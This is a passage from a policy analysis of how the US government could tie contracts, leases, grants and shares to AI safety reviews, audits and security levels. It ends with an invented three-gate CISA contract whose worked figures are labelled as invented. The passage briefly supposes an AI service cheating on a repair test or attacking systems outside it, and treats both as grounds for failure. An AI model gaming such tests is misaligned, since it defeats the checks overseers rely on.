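*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed to President Trump in May that companies have to pass a safety review of their new models before receiving federal contracts. The rule would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing to train frontier (the most advanced) models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would develop the methods.

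Losing all federal business would hurt a company more than losing one tranche, but perhaps not enough to make it accept delayed releases. Suppose a company sells $500 million a year to federal agencies at a 20% profit margin (these figures are invented). Exclusion would cost it $100 million a year in profit, less than half of the $208 million that a one-month delay cost in the earlier example. The company would accept a review that ran alongside its own final checks, but might refuse one that delayed every release.

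The government may also be in a dispute with the company it is reviewing, as DoD was with Anthropic. The letter proposes that reviewers recuse themselves if their agency is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. It also suggests GAO audits and a public catalogue of test methods and findings.

A private audit would put more distance between the buyer and the checker. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that agencies require one before they buy AI services, with the strictest terms for health and defence. The agency would specify which risks the audit must cover, what accreditation the auditor needs and how much assurance the audit must give. The paper defines four levels of assurance:

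- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and a view of the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

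The auditors would examine the company as well as the model, including systems the company uses only internally. To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. A non-profit oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

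Unless the contract says which findings are acceptable, a company could meet an audit requirement with a damning report. The agency would also have to write much of the standard itself because, according to Brundage and colleagues, existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards. There may also be too few auditors, and the paper warns that requiring more audits than they can perform would encourage them to cut corners. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know these difficulties well but might also gain from demand for audits.

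### Paying companies to resist theft

A stolen model could give a foreign government or criminal group the same abilities as its developer, without any of the developer's safeguards. Researchers at the think tank RAND rank protection against theft on a scale from SL-1 to SL-5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate how long an AI company would need to reach the upper levels:

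| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| SL-3 | Moderately sophisticated | About one year |
| SL-4 | Highly sophisticated | Two to three years |
| SL-5 | States with billion-dollar budgets | At least five years, with government help |

Companies have little commercial reason to adopt the highest security levels, SL-4 and SL-5. Each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, and much of the benefit goes to the public. The Institute for Progress adds that a developer that invests enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind its rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore predicts that companies will not adopt either level unless the government requires all of them to do so and helps them.

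Gekker and colleagues list "procurement commitments tied to verified security levels" among several ways to share the cost, alongside subsidies and tax incentives. They do not say how much the government should promise to buy. An invented example suggests that it could be a great deal. Suppose SL-5 costs a company $3 billion over five years and saves it $1 billion in expected losses from theft. The government must make up the other $2 billion. If the company earns 20% profit on its sales, it would need extra orders worth:

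$2 billion ÷ 0.20 = $10 billion

That is $2 billion a year, or about 15% of DoD's portfolio for AI and autonomous systems. The commitment costs the government little extra if it needs the AI services anyway, and a $2 billion subsidy is far cheaper if it doesn't.

A company can confine some changes to a military version of its model, but it has to secure every copy, because a thief who cannot reach the government's copy may steal the one that serves ordinary customers. This makes a security condition expensive, but it also benefits the public.

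The condition would also create work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories and employs three of the paper's authors. RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about this connection and asked them to look for recommendations it might have influenced.

### Land, power and computing

In January 2025, President Biden's executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* told DoD and the Department of Energy each to find at least three federal sites for AI data centres. Companies would lease the land, pay for construction and bring clean power. They would also have to meet security requirements and help assess the national security risks of models developed there. The order thus made access to building sites, which AI companies badly wanted, conditional on helping to provide evidence about their models.

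President Trump revoked it that July. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also opens federal land to data centres, but it selects projects mainly by size, for example by whether they have at least $500 million in committed investment. It does not require model testing as a condition of access.

Leasing land to a company gives a government a different kind of leverage from funding it. A company can leave and keep the tranches it has received, but it can't take a finished data centre with it, so the government's power to end the lease becomes a greater threat once the company has built. Companies will therefore insist on long leases that are hard to terminate, or build on private land instead.

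A staged lease could limit the threat. On a site with room for 1,000 megawatts, for example, the government might release power in 250-megawatt blocks, each after a security inspection. A company that failed an inspection would lose the next block but keep the ones it had built. A company would accept these terms only if private sites with enough power were scarce, because otherwise it could expand elsewhere without an inspection.

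The government could also offer secure computing. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the Department of Energy's laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets, give AI companies access to highly secure facilities. Civilian agencies might need new powers to negotiate such staged agreements. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes extending OTAs to the whole government and rapidly expanding secure computing for sensitive work.

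### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

In the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called for an AI version of the COVID-19 vaccine programme. Its goal would be an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal, set benchmarks and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies. It would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. Laye was certain this would produce the automated researcher within a year but offered no calculation to support the date.

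He does not say what a company would receive for passing a test or lose for failing one. The vaccine programme took on risks that some companies could not have borne alone. The leading AI companies are already spending heavily to automate research, so public money would probably change their plans much less.

The goal also makes the programme hard to use for safety. A reward for speed would encourage companies to use the automated researcher internally before anyone outside had examined it. Laye cites a workshop at which six forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, but identified a serious gap in the companies' defences against espionage. This finding supports the security conditions above more than it supports a race to automate research.

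### Safety tools that few others will buy

The government has more influence over products that have no large private market. The Institute for Progress recommends federal research on defences that companies would not develop unaided, such as software that automatically rewrites insecure code in critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues more broadly for research to make AI systems more reliable and harder to manipulate. Auditors also need new tools before they can work at AAL-3 or AAL-4. One candidate is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model.

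The White House took a small step in this direction with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order signed in June. It gave OMB 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for AI that detects software flaws. The order also calls for better access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations need protection but may be unable to afford it, so the government could become the main buyer on their behalf.

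A tamper-resistant device for storing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would suit staged funding well. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth among their security priorities. Success is also fairly easy to check, because the funder can hire skilled attackers and see whether they can extract the weights.

Suppose a small firm must spend $20 million on a prototype with a 50% chance of success, then $40 million on a finished device with a 60% chance. The overall chance is 30%, and the firm expects to spend:

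$20 million + (0.5 × $40 million) = $40 million

If the government offers only an advance purchase, the order must bring the firm a profit of $133 million to make the attempt worthwhile, since 30% of $133 million is $40 million. If the government also pays $20 million for a working prototype, the profit on the order need be only $100 million. The expected public cost of persuading the firm is $40 million either way, but with the milestone payment the firm never has more than $40 million of its own at risk, instead of $60 million. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.)

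The firm would also have few alternatives to government business, so it might accept inspections that OpenAI or Google would refuse. It would depend less on the government if AI companies began to buy the device, but by then the government would have achieved much of what it wanted. Tools that find software flaws need more care, because they can help attackers as well as defenders.

### Intel's milestones become shares

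A government can also take part ownership of a company, as the United States did with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In November 2024 the Commerce Department had agreed to subsidise Intel's factories, with payments tied to project milestones. By the following August it had paid $2.2 billion, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025). Intel's $2.9 billion loss in the latest quarter made it doubtful whether the company could meet the terms.

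Intel and the government then amended these terms. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the amendment removed the project milestones and certain other conditions on payment. Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and immediately received the remaining $5.695 billion. The amendment also ended the government's right to share in each project's cash flow above a set level, and all workforce requirements except those required by law. Some restrictions remained, including limits on expanding chip production in certain countries and a ban on using the subsidy for dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaks them, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

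In return, the government received 274.6 million shares and a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more under certain conditions. Intel put another 158.7 million shares into escrow, to be released as the government pays $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for DoD. Excluding the warrant, the shares came to 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). They cost $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in all.

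The escrow arrangement reverses a milestone contract. Instead of a company earning money by showing results, the government earns shares by paying money.

The government's stake in Intel is passive, with no board seat or governance rights, and the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board (Chowdhry, 2025, *Intel*). It therefore has less say than an ordinary investor with a stake of the same size.

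| | Milestone funder | Government as Intel's shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Can it withhold money? | Yes, until the firm meets the milestone | Not the factory subsidy, which it has already paid |
| Can it ask for test results? | Yes, if the contract says so | The shares bring no such power |
| Can it influence management? | Through the conditions for the next payment | Hardly, because it votes with the board |
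| Does it gain if the firm prospers? | Only if the contract shares the profits | Yes, through the share price |

In the earlier model by Cornelli and Yosha, an investor that holds convertible debt can either stop the project or share its profits. The Commerce Department kept a share of the profits but gave up most of its power to stop the project.

The conversion may not have been a bad bargain, since withholding money from a company in trouble might have delayed the factories further, and taxpayers now own a stake that can rise in value. But other companies may conclude that if they struggle badly enough, the government will drop their milestones too. Intel also warned investors that the stake could have "adverse consequences", according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025).

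Owning shares in an AI company would also give the government a financial reason to avoid delays. If it owned 10% of the company that lost $208 million by waiting a month for a safety test, its part of the loss would be about $21 million. When buying shares, the government could negotiate for a board seat or the right to inspect models, but it could also get the right to inspect through a contract, without buying any shares.

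### Existing tests as regulatory milestones

BARDA could rely on the FDA to decide whether a vaccine had met its last milestone, but the June executive order does not provide for a comparable decision about AI models. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

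A contract could easily make that access a milestone, since officials would know whether they had received it. The contract should not pay a company for having its model designated as covered, because the designation means that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous, not that it is safe.

CAISI could give a verdict if Congress or the president told it to, but it would need more money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little to assess models reliably. Axios reported that a draft federal bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks both the power and the resources to evaluate the most advanced systems independently.

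The criteria would also have to be public, because a company that can't tell what it must do to pass will put little value on a payment that depends on passing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents companies from releasing models, using criteria it has not specified. On 12 June 2026, for instance, the administration issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5.

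Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, but passing such an audit may be a weak milestone for government funding. The Illinois law, S.B. 315, is one of a group of state laws that focus on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm that a company followed its own framework without finding that the framework was good enough. If a payment depended on the audit, the company could weaken its framework to make the audit easier to pass.

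A funder could avoid this by writing minimum standards into the contract and using the state audit to check them. The funder would need a substitute auditor in case the state audit requirement disappeared, because the draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Contract conditions or direct regulation

Third Way would require every frontier model to pass a government review before release, instead of using contracts. This is simpler because the government does not have to pay each company enough to persuade it. It also reaches developers that don't want public money. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audit conditions in purchasing, concede that such conditions will miss some frontier developers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritise releasing its systems outside the company.

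A law can also impose the same delay on every domestic competitor and cover models in internal use. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) combines minimum federal standards and independent checks with government oversight of internal models and the automation of AI research. Voluntary arrangements are least reliable for information about these last two areas. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects companies to share too little as the disadvantages of openness grow for them.

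Contract conditions can take effect before formal rulemaking. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft clause on large language models in March 2026 and put the final version into effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause requires human oversight, records of what an AI system did, and notice of security incidents within 72 hours.

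Contracts also let an agency try out requirements before Congress applies them to everyone. GSA's first draft of its language model clause banned AI components from outside the United States, and a later draft could have covered contractors that used a language model only incidentally. After industry criticism, GSA removed the ban and limited the clause to purchases in which the language model is an important feature, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Correcting a requirement takes months when it is in a contract clause but may take years when it is in a statute. However, the companies that criticize a clause are the ones that must obey it, so narrowing it in response does not always improve it.

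Whoever writes the conditions can also use them for political ends. The James Madison Institute warns that the government might start by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The rules on ideological neutrality show that federal purchasing is already open to this. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that OMB tells agencies to add the rules to existing contracts, where practicable, before exercising an option to extend them, so an extension can depend on the company accepting a new condition. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that DoD's model contract wording, issued in October 2026, gives a company 15 business days to respond when officials object to an output. A law could contain equally bad requirements, but Congress would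 have to debate them in public.

The government has also used funding conditions to discourage state AI regulation. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective.

An agency can reasonably use a contract to make sure that the AI it buys is secure and does its job, but only a law can reliably protect the public from a model whose developer does not need the contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants contract conditions first and then a statute, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order.

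### A three-gate contract for an AI security service

A workable contract would require things that cost the company little and outsiders can check. Suppose the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wants an AI service that repairs software flaws for small hospitals and water utilities. An AI company will build the service on a copy of its general-purpose model, in an isolated system. The terms and figures below are invented.

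| Gate | Evidence | Cost of the stage to the company | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6: access and security | Examiners can inspect the service, its monitoring records and reports of misbehaviour, and the isolated system meets SL-3 | $30 million | $40 million |
| Month 18: performance | The service repairs at least 120 of 200 flaws it has not seen before, without breaking the software or attacking anything outside the test | $45 million | $60 million |
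| Month 36: use | Six months of reliable service at 50 sites, and the isolated system meets SL-4 | $65 million | $100 million |

Total funding is capped at $200 million. CISA obligates $40 million at the start and holds options on the later stages. Half of the money depends on passing the last gate, so the company keeps a strong reason to finish.

Dealing with the examiners costs the company $5 million in staff time at each gate. At the start, V is $60 million and K is $15 million, so V − K is $45 million. It falls to $40 million after the first gate and $30 million after the second. If the company could earn $20 million by using its engineers elsewhere, it would accept the terms at every gate. It would refuse if a further condition delayed its general model for a month, at a cost of $208 million.

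An accredited auditor should judge the results instead of CISA, which wants the service to start. CAISI, which is in a different department, would choose and pay the auditor. The company could correct factual errors in the auditor's report but could not block it. If CISA wanted to continue after a failure, it would have to publish its reasons. The auditor would keep the test flaws secret and count any cheating as a failed repair.

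The second gate uses 200 flaws because a small test would not reliably distinguish good services from poor ones. The pass mark is 60%, and the table compares a service that can repair 65% of flaws with one that can repair 55%.

| Size of test | Chance that the better service passes | Chance that the weaker service passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flaws | 76% | 41% |
| 200 flaws | 94% | 9% |

A company that fails receives no payment for that gate, but may try once more within 60 days on a new set of flaws. The second attempt raises the weaker service's chance of passing to about 17%, which is a reason not to allow a third. After a second failure, CISA lets the remaining options lapse. CISA could fund two companies through the first gate for an extra $40 million, so that it would have an alternative if one failed. If CISA stops for any reason other than a failed gate, it pays for the work done,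 plus a fee agreed in advance.

The contract also needs a rule for updates. GSA's clause already requires 30 days' written notice before a contractor adds or replaces a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If a model's developer retires it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing. These deadlines give officials time to test a new model. Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings lapse automatically when the facts they rest on change. The CISA contract combines the two ideas:

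- For a new or retrained model, the company gives 30 days' notice and the auditor repeats the second-gate test with new flaws. The old version stays in service until the new one passes.
- For a smaller change, such as new instructions or filters, the auditor runs a one-day check. A clear fall in performance triggers the full test.
- For an urgent security repair, the company installs the change at once and the auditor tests it within ten days.

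Except during an urgent repair, days on which the service runs an untested version do not count towards the six months required at the third gate, so the company loses time, and eventually money, if it updates without telling anyone. It must also keep the old version available for 90 days after offering a replacement. Otherwise it could force CISA to choose between an untested model and no service.
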